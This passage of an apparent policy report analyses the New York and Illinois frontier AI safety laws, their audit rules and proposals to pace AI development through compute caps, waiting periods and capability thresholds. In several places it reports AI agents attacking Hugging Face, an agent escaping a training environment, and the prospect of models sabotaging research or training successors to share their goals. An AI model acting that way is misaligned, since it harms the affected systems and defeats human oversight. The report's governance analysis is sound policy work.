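Hochul could ask for changes sooner. In September 2026 she said she would explore ways to build on the law (WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026)). Spangler reports that she raised the possibility of a kill switch, which would be another safety minimum.

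DIGIT could also help other states, since it has discretion to share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would give officials elsewhere earlier warning of risks from unreleased models, but only if the developers had assessed those risks and reported them candidly.

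### Alignment with California or a win for industry

Hochul gave two reasons for the rewrite. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She also said that following California would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

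Industry groups had first tried to stop the bill. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reported that in May 2025 several trade associations objected to its "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". In their letter, R Street's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), they argued for regulating specific misuse instead. After the bill passed, Hedger (2025) asked Hochul to veto it on behalf of NetChoice, a technology trade group, and warned in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* of a harmful "patchwork" of state rules. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, feared that New York would lose its place as a hub for AI.

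Another trade group, the CCIA (2025), complained that developers would be liable for actions beyond their control. The June text had partly addressed this. When another person used a model to cause harm, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm.

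The rewrite pleased much of the industry. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York technology companies, called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the signed version, according to Andrews, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination of the two states' laws "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred a federal standard.

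The sponsors also claimed a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Their joint announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), emphasised the new office, the shorter deadline and the higher fines for repeat violations. These improved on Hochul's first offer but were small gains compared with the bill passed in June. In the running example, even the maximum fine for repeat violations fell from about a tenth of the training compute cost to about a hundredth.

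The aim of aligning the bill with SB 53 is hard to separate from industry pressure, because companies lobbied for that alignment. Axios reported that technology lobbyists negotiated changes to bring the bill closer to SB 53, arguing that uniform rules would give companies certainty. Transformer reported that a campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had spent at least $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in the state. Berman and Oberfield also concluded that pressure from technology companies and others led Hochul to soften the bill.

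Some evidence suggests that Hochul did more than follow the local industry's instructions. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE bill's wording to California's, and that Hochul's draft went further than the group had asked. One of them guessed that a campaign advertisement against Bores had frightened her, while her spokesperson denied that donations influenced her decisions. The sources were anonymous and critical of the rewrite, so their account of her motives deserves caution. Hochul was also negotiating while President Trump prepared and signed an order against state AI laws, which may have made aligning with California more attractive.

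Hochul's reasons explain some changes better than others. A common standard is a good reason to use California's definitions and report formats, because it saves companies from preparing two sets of documents. It is a weaker reason to remove the release ban. A developer could have published the same framework in both states and still kept an unreasonably dangerous model off the market in New York, although in practice it might have had to delay the model everywhere.

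Hochul's complaint about specificity applies more directly to the ban. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. The concern is fair for a company deciding whether to release a model worth billions. But Hochul struck out the rule when she could have asked legislators to define the term or to let the new office define it.

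The trade groups had objected to pre-deployment duties from the start, and the release ban disappeared after they lobbied Hochul. This sequence suggests that companies won the ban's removal, though she might have dropped it without their pressure. Neither the June bill nor the earlier draft with the audit contained a pace limit, so the companies did not have to defeat one.

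## Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act

Illinois enacted the yearly outside audit requirement that legislators in California and New York had removed from their own bills. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to check whether they comply with the Act's main duties and their own safety frameworks. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), this duty has "no analog in California or New York law". The Act includes neither a release ban nor a pace limit.

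### What Illinois borrowed

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "core regulatory template" shared by the three state laws. The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the disclosure duties in California's SB 53 almost word for word, along with SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident. An escape like the one at Hugging Face would therefore probably go unreported in Illinois too. Illinois also adopted New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and ownership statement.

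| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fee | No | Yes | Yes |
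| State body can add reporting duties | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly third-party audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The Act takes effect in January 2027, but its most burdensome parts start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The delay hardly matters for the framework, because the same companies must already publish one in California.

Illinois protects whistleblowers outside the safety team better than California does. The Illinois Whistleblower Act already covers any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to the public, whether or not the danger involves breaking a law. SB 315 extends the Act to good-faith reports of any violation of the new law. These reports could also help the auditors, since an employee may know about a skipped test that isn't recorded in the files.

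### Who audits, and what they may see

A large frontier developer must retain an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the public may not see a first report until well after January 2028.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor doesn't need a state licence, but it must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) mentions small specialist firms that only evaluate AI and large accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG as candidates. The specialists probably know more about testing models, and the accountants more about checking whether a large company follows its own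 procedures.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer. They might not exclude a firm that earns most of its income from consulting for the developer, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee this year is fixed.

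The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. To protect its secrets or public safety, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't explicitly give the auditor access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs to run the model to check a claim about safeguards, but a developer might reply that the test records are enough. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can evaluate a model directly.

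### What the auditor certifies

The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports and send the state summaries of risks from internal use. Section 10 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor can compare a company's public statements with its own test results. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in another section. However, the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor can check whether the developer did what it promised.

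The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The report lists the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

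Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer may withhold trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. State officials may therefore never read the full findings unless they obtain them through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

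Suppose the developer in the earlier example promises in its framework to test every new model for help with pathogens, then skips the test to meet a launch date. The auditor should find this and report it as a material deviation. If the framework never promised the test, the auditor has no deviation to report, however dangerous the model is. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a non-profit that helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a company could do everything in its framework, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

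### Whether a bad audit can stop a release

The Act doesn't require a developer to pass an audit before releasing a model, or to withdraw a model after failing one. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The Act doesn't authorize the attorney general to seek an order blocking a release. But it preserves remedies under other laws, so the state could try a broader statute, as California did against OpenAI.

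The timing also limits what an audit can do. Audits take place once a year regardless of the developer's release schedule, so a company may have replaced a model before anyone reports on how it was tested. Wisor said model capabilities double every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase between audits.

An audit can still change a developer's behaviour. A published finding that a company broke a safety promise would embarrass it in front of customers and give the attorney general evidence for a case. A company that expects an outsider to read its test records has a stronger reason to run the tests. It also has a reason to promise less, because a short, vague framework is easier to follow.

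An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, would have required auditors to list every place where a developer's protocol was too unclear to judge. The bill, which did not become law, would also have required developers to publish a risk report every 90 days on their most dangerous models, released or not. The attorney general could have asked a court to intervene, which might have stopped a release or even a training run, but only if a developer's activities presented "an imminent threat of catastrophic harm". The bill set no compute cap, capability threshold or waiting period.

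### How the audit changed in May

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first full draft of the new law on 11 May 2026. That draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), already required yearly audits from 2027 but said almost nothing about who could perform them. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that it would not stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, as Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

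Eight days later, Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which moved the start of the audits to 2028 and added the rules on competence, conflicts of interest and payment. According to Schweikert, the emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all made recommendations or requests.

Some of the changes made the audit less revealing. In the first draft, auditors had to report any instance of noncompliance, and the developer could withhold parts of the report from the state only where federal law required it. The second draft required auditors to report only material deviations and allowed the wider redactions that are now law. It is unclear who asked for these two changes. Within about a week, the audit had become more professional and more private, but it was still required.

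Neither draft included a release ban or a pace limit among the developer's duties, so lobbyists had none to remove in May.

### Near-unanimous support

The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later (Governing, 2026). All five opponents were Republicans. California's Senate had approved SB 53, which does not require an audit, by a smaller margin, 29 to 8. The Illinois legislature acted despite President Trump's order against state AI laws. Edly-Allen dismissed the order, telling the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent" (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

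OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI's support was a marked change from 2024, when it opposed SB 1047. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team told senators in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York had a role in creating "a de facto national direction of travel". Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer would have little reason to follow a different standard elsewhere.

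The bill also required relatively little of these two companies, since the auditor would hold them only to commitments they had chosen. An audit could even help a careful developer by exposing competitors that break their commitments. The two companies' support may have been sincere, but it is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a rule that delayed their models.

The sponsors presented the law as a way to make AI development safer rather than slower. Edly-Allen wanted safeguards "in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, and said that government had responded to each with safeguards rather than a ban. He also mentioned Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered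 too dangerous to release to the public, a decision that the Act still leaves to the company.

The Illinois law complicates the lobbying explanation. Two leading developers backed a law stricter than California's, and almost every legislator voted for it, yet its sponsors did not propose a pace limit. They may have wanted only safeguards, or known that a stricter bill would lose the companies' support. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that SB 315 built on what lawmakers thought was politically achievable. He worried that such modest standards might become the long-term norm.

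### The objections to the audit

Several trade groups opposed the audit requirement, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that companies could not comply because there were no recognised standards for auditing frontier model safety, no certified auditors and no established methods. It asked legislators to remove the requirement, or at least to study whether qualified auditors could exist before requiring companies to hire them. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety.

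These groups were right that the field is immature. Auditors have no agreed test for whether a company's safeguards against bioweapons are "adequate". But much of their work is simpler, such as checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether the results reached the people who approved the release, and whether the published summary matches the results. The year's delay also gives auditors time to prepare, and California's criteria for certifying independent verification organisations, due by May 2027, may supply part of the missing standard. If legislators waited for a mature profession before requiring audits, few firms would have a reason to build one.

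NetChoice also attacked child safety rules and a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", but neither is among the duties in the two May drafts or the final text. NetChoice's complaint that companies would have to guess what risk is reasonable would apply to New York's original RAISE bill, but not to the Illinois bill.

Jeremy Kudon, who leads the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an expensive burden for firms with few or no lawyers. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt, which would exclude most of the firms he described. He replied that $500 million would soon be a modest sum in AI, and that small companies adapting large open models might also count as frontier developers. The final definition makes the second outcome less likely, because it covers a person who trains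 a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model would use far fewer.

Kudon's stronger argument was that the three states were supposed to follow the same framework in the first year of such laws, and Illinois had departed from it. The same wish for uniformity had helped justify removing New York's release ban. Yet Illinois kept the common definitions and reporting forms, added its own requirement and still won the support of two of the companies that had asked for alignment, so a state can evidently be stricter while using a shared template.

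In September, after the Hugging Face attack, Illinois's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, joined a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate the industry. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), they wanted federal oversight of safety testing and legislation to ensure that development occurs "at an intentional pace". Raoul will enforce SB 315, but it doesn't give him the power to set the pace of development.

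## Proposals to limit pace by law

None of the four frontier AI laws limits pace, although people have been proposing such limits since 2023. The early proposals included few details about how a limit would work. In the second half of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers and two of the leading companies began to provide those details.

### The six-month pause

The best-known early proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly, but no legislature took up the idea.

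The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Legislators would have struggled to turn this into a statute. Most legislatures need more than six months to pass a contested law. California's SB 1047 took longer than that to reach the governor's desk, and the EU's AI Act took about three years. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so a court would have had trouble determining which systems were more powerful.

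Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made a different criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" at the time because nobody could say what developers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compared trying to solve their alignment problems (getting them to reliably do what people intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

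This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but the letter did suggest a use for the pause. Developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit them. That work doesn't depend much on how capable the models are. Illinois won't have its first audits until 2028, partly because the auditing profession barely exists, and starting in 2023 would have helped.

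Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems had been speeding up AI research considerably since about the summer of 2026, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also argued that current models are good subjects for safety research, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

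### What the AI workers asked for

In July 2026, AI company staff signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which was more cautious than the 2023 statement. As quoted by Lifland and colleagues, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They left open whether and when anyone should use those tools.

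That openness probably helped collect signatures, but it gave legislators nothing to enact. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that "no one knows what that means". He distinguishes pacing from a pause, which he thinks would leave the world to resume development later from a worse position. Pacing means adjusting the speed of development to how well security and public institutions are coping. Until advocates specify a mechanism, opponents can misrepresent what they want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

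### Capping the compute used for research

In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published some mechanisms for limiting the pace of AI development. In the simplest, the government would order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. Lifland and colleagues regard this mechanism as a stopgap.

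The next option would let some research continue. A company would have to spend perhaps 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and another 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. An auditor would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so the company would instead have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. If it used this share to improve its models, its competitors could use the improvements too. The government would measure the capabilities of frontier models and adjust the percentages if progress was still too fast.

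*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a more direct cap in November. As a first step, each company would log every job on its chips and convert usage on different kinds of chip into a common unit. It would then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. The second step is to limit the share for capabilities research, for example to 15%.

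Suppose the developer in the earlier example needs three months for its run of 3 × 10^26 operations, using the whole 64%. Under a 15% cap, the same run would take nearly 13 months, and the developer could do no other capabilities research in the meantime. The cap also covers experiments, so it would slow the search for better algorithms, which a cap on training compute alone would not do.

But a cap on the share of compute gets looser as a company grows. If the developer bought a little over four times as many chips, 15% would give it as much research compute as 64% had before. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests avoiding this by fixing research compute at zero or at 10% of what the company was spending at the end of 2026.

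Deciding which jobs count toward the cap is the harder problem. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit they have no precise definition. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The cap would limit some safety research if the definition were read strictly, and companies would relabel their capabilities research as safety work if it were read leniently.

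The first step, publishing audited figures on compute, is a disclosure duty that a legislature could add to a law like SB 53 without limiting anyone's pace. The second step, the 15% limit, is a compute cap. Larsen and Dean argue that almost any pace limit needs the disclosure step first, because otherwise a company could break the rule using chips nobody knows about.

### Waiting before a model builds its successor

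In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

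The speed limit is a waiting period. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main passage, under which, for an initial 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

If the developer in the example finished training a model on 1 March, a 90-day wait would prevent it from using that model in its capabilities research until 30 May. In the meantime, it could sell the model to customers, provided it met the other safety rules, and its researchers could keep using the previous model.

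Amodei chose a waiting period because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to make chips run calculations more efficiently and to write code that filters data, and he sees no need to ban that. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person understanding the process. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow this. A waiting period puts people back into the process at each generation, so the law doesn't have to list which research tasks a model may do.

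The delay also gives people time to find out whether the new model is trustworthy before it influences the next one. Lifland and colleagues, who had proposed a nine-month delay, point out that a capable model might sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

A company could improve its model a little every week and argue that no single update met the "significantly greater" threshold and started the waiting period. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that had completed its wait, so that small improvements added up. Auditors would also have to check what people inside the company were using the new model for, since an engineer who asks it to fix a bug may be working on the billing system or on the next training run.

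Lifland and Dean compared waiting periods with compute caps in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They judged caps about as good or slightly better because caps slow research at once, though waiting periods have longer-lasting structural benefits. They would combine the two if politics allowed, and otherwise push for whichever was clearly more feasible.

### Capability thresholds and the power to block training

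Amodei's position on blocking models became stricter during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would need outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The federal government could block the release of a model with unacceptable risks, and a regulator would enforce this conditional ban.

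The November outline extends the power to what happens inside a company. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would check whether the safeguards worked as described. If training or internal use presented an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could stop it through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

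The first draft of SB 1047 also barred some training runs, but it left the initial judgement to the developer. Under Amodei's outline, a public authority could overrule the company before anything had gone wrong. This power would still enforce a safety minimum, because the government could use it only if it found an unacceptable risk.

The fifth element does limit pace, because it would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Suppose a developer's model, halfway through training, became able to break into a well-defended company network without help. If the law had set a threshold at that capability, the developer would have to show that its monitoring and security had improved enough before it could continue. A developer that had made those improvements in advance might not have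 to stop.

Amodei therefore favours thresholds over caps on research compute, according to Lifland, who disagrees with him. This fits Amodei's September definition of pacing as giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models without halting technical progress. A threshold delays only developers whose safeguards are behind, whereas a cap would delay every developer, however good its safeguards, and give none of them a reason to improve.

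Westover objects that thresholds work only if people can tell when safeguards are good enough. Nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of causing a catastrophe is safe, so assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve models. Companies might carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". Assessors might also favour some companies over others, or hold a model back for too long.

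Even perfect assessments would leave some dangers, because a thief could steal a company's research before the company built any forbidden model. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A company might also avoid the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour if a bad result could halt its work.

Westover would start immediately with blunter rules, such as a six-month wait or a cap on research compute, and use the time to develop better ways to assess risk. The argument is persuasive for the next year or two, since an auditor can count chips far more reliably than it can estimate the chance that a model will escape. It is weaker over a longer period, because a legislature that imposed a cap would eventually need a reason to raise it, and the obvious reason would be that safeguards had improved. Lifland accepts that the government should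 be able to block training despite the contested judgements involved, because otherwise companies would weigh the risks of their own activities.

Amodei's account of his earlier position also helps explain the laws of 2025. In June he said the reason for starting with disclosure was that early rules might have missed the real risks, much as California's experts had argued. But he described transparency laws and similar measures as "not enough" and said they "have felt like all that was possible". Anthropic thus supported SB 53 partly because of its view of the evidence and partly because of its guess about what policymakers would accept.

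### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Reece (2026) writes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei is more worried about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more worried about how much smarter than people it is allowed to become.

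OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. To calculate it, a tester takes the probability the model gave each actual next word or word fragment, averages the negative logarithms, and raises *e* to the result. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely words.

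Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has some advantages as a legal threshold. It changes smoothly as models improve, and it can still track progress after models have mastered the hardest questions on an exam. But scores are comparable only if everyone tests on the same text and divides it up in the same way. Perplexity also doesn't measure danger. A developer can use later training or better tools to make a model much better at hacking without changing its underlying ability to predict text, and a law that relied on perplexity alone would miss those gains.

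OpenAI's essay does not name a first limit. It says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the essay also does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

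OpenAI's essay accepts the principle of a capability threshold, which no enacted frontier AI law contains, but it addresses the proposal to laboratories and names no government enforcer. Altman evidently does not oppose a role for governments, since he had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. However, OpenAI itself argues that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and a rule without an enforcer gives them little protection. An agreement among competitors could also raise antitrust problems.

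### The companies' voluntary delays

Both companies have slowed some of their own work. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has taken several steps, which Parekh lists and which the company calls experiments and not permanent commitments:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security teams may use it at once.
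- It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after dozens who had already moved.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training for six weeks because it wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei, the company's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

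The AI Futures Project has estimated how much some of these measures would slow AI development. Its figures come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain, but they allow a rough comparison of the measures.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
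| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI systems | About a year |

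The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's researchers can keep working during it, and the run will use any better methods they find. Lifland thinks the forecasting model understates the delay slightly. Amodei's description can still be fair, because a company may lose six weeks of sales to a rival even if the industry barely slows.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits would then delay the catastrophe he expects by 84 days. He considers even this figure generous because he assumes no progress during the waits. Lifland's smaller estimates for the same rule allow for such progress.

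Amodei concedes that two weeks is short, but argues that it prevents the fastest kind of loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one, and gives human researchers some time to study the new model. These benefits are worth having, and Lifland also sees value in practising the technique. But a company that finds a serious problem on day 10 will probably need more than four days to fix it. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. This reluctance is a good argument for a law, which would bind every company at once.

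### Congress after the midterms

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. The drafts include the FRONTIER Act, another by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and a Senate draft with a power to block unsafe models, similar to the one Amodei proposed in June. That power is a safety minimum because a model that proved safe could go ahead no matter how capable it was or how soon it followed the previous one.

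The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. According to Parekh, several other technology executives welcomed Amodei's September proposal, and Washington then called it a hoax. However, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended steps similar to one part of the proposal, which was to place outside evaluators inside AI companies.

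Testing and evaluation have better prospects than a waiting period or a compute cap because members of both parties can defend them as ordinary product safety, and the administration has already endorsed something close to them. Some state officials want more. In September, 26 attorneys general wrote to Congress asking for development at "an intentional pace", but their request is general and leaves Congress to choose the mechanism.

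A federal law could also make pace limits harder to enact if it displaced state law without setting a pace limit itself. Amodei wants any federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports approvingly that Amodei also opposes letting companies use compliance to shield themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz would accept federal preemption on subjects such as deepfakes and child safety, but for frontier models he would accept only the narrowest form.

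### Votes against data centers

Voters have had more success in stopping data centers than in slowing AI directly. On 3 November 2026, they voted on 41 local measures to restrict construction in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centers in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

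The campaigns were mostly about local effects. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' complaints. Amodei wrote in June that AI companies should pay for any increase in electricity prices, and Anthropic has pledged to do so. If such a pledge ended the opposition in a town, it would satisfy the voters without slowing AI's pace. Amodei thinks the hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI. That may be true of some voters, but a higher electricity bill is enough reason for a household to object.

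A local ban is also a poor way to limit pace. The developer can build in another county or country, since a training run doesn't have to take place near its users. A national moratorium on construction would be harder to avoid and might slow the growth of training compute within a few years. But it would leave existing chips running, and companies would decide how to divide them between research and serving customers. A company short of compute might serve fewer customers to protect its research, whereas Larsen and Dean want it to cut research and keep serving customers.

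Local measures against data centers are best classified as land-use and environmental rules, but they could slow AI development if enough towns adopt them. They would then act as an unplanned limit on compute, with no test of capability or risk and no rule for when to relax it.

### Whether to stop altogether

Some critics think all these proposals are too mild. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's first pacing proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but after the second essay he compared it to slowing only to 85. He says the driver should stop in either case. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals continue.

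Lifland also wants to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to show China that the United States is serious and allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He doubts that domestic law alone can make the risk very small, because he thinks solving alignment will take many years. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about the US acting alone, because it has about nine times China's AI compute.

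Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from overregulating AI is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She also thinks a society that stopped developing AI would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people would not forget what AI could offer.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that recent AI progress has depended on enormous investment and that investors are easily frightened. If a pause drove them away, they might not return, and AI would improve only as fast as ordinary advances in chips allowed. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than accepting even a moderate risk of extinction.

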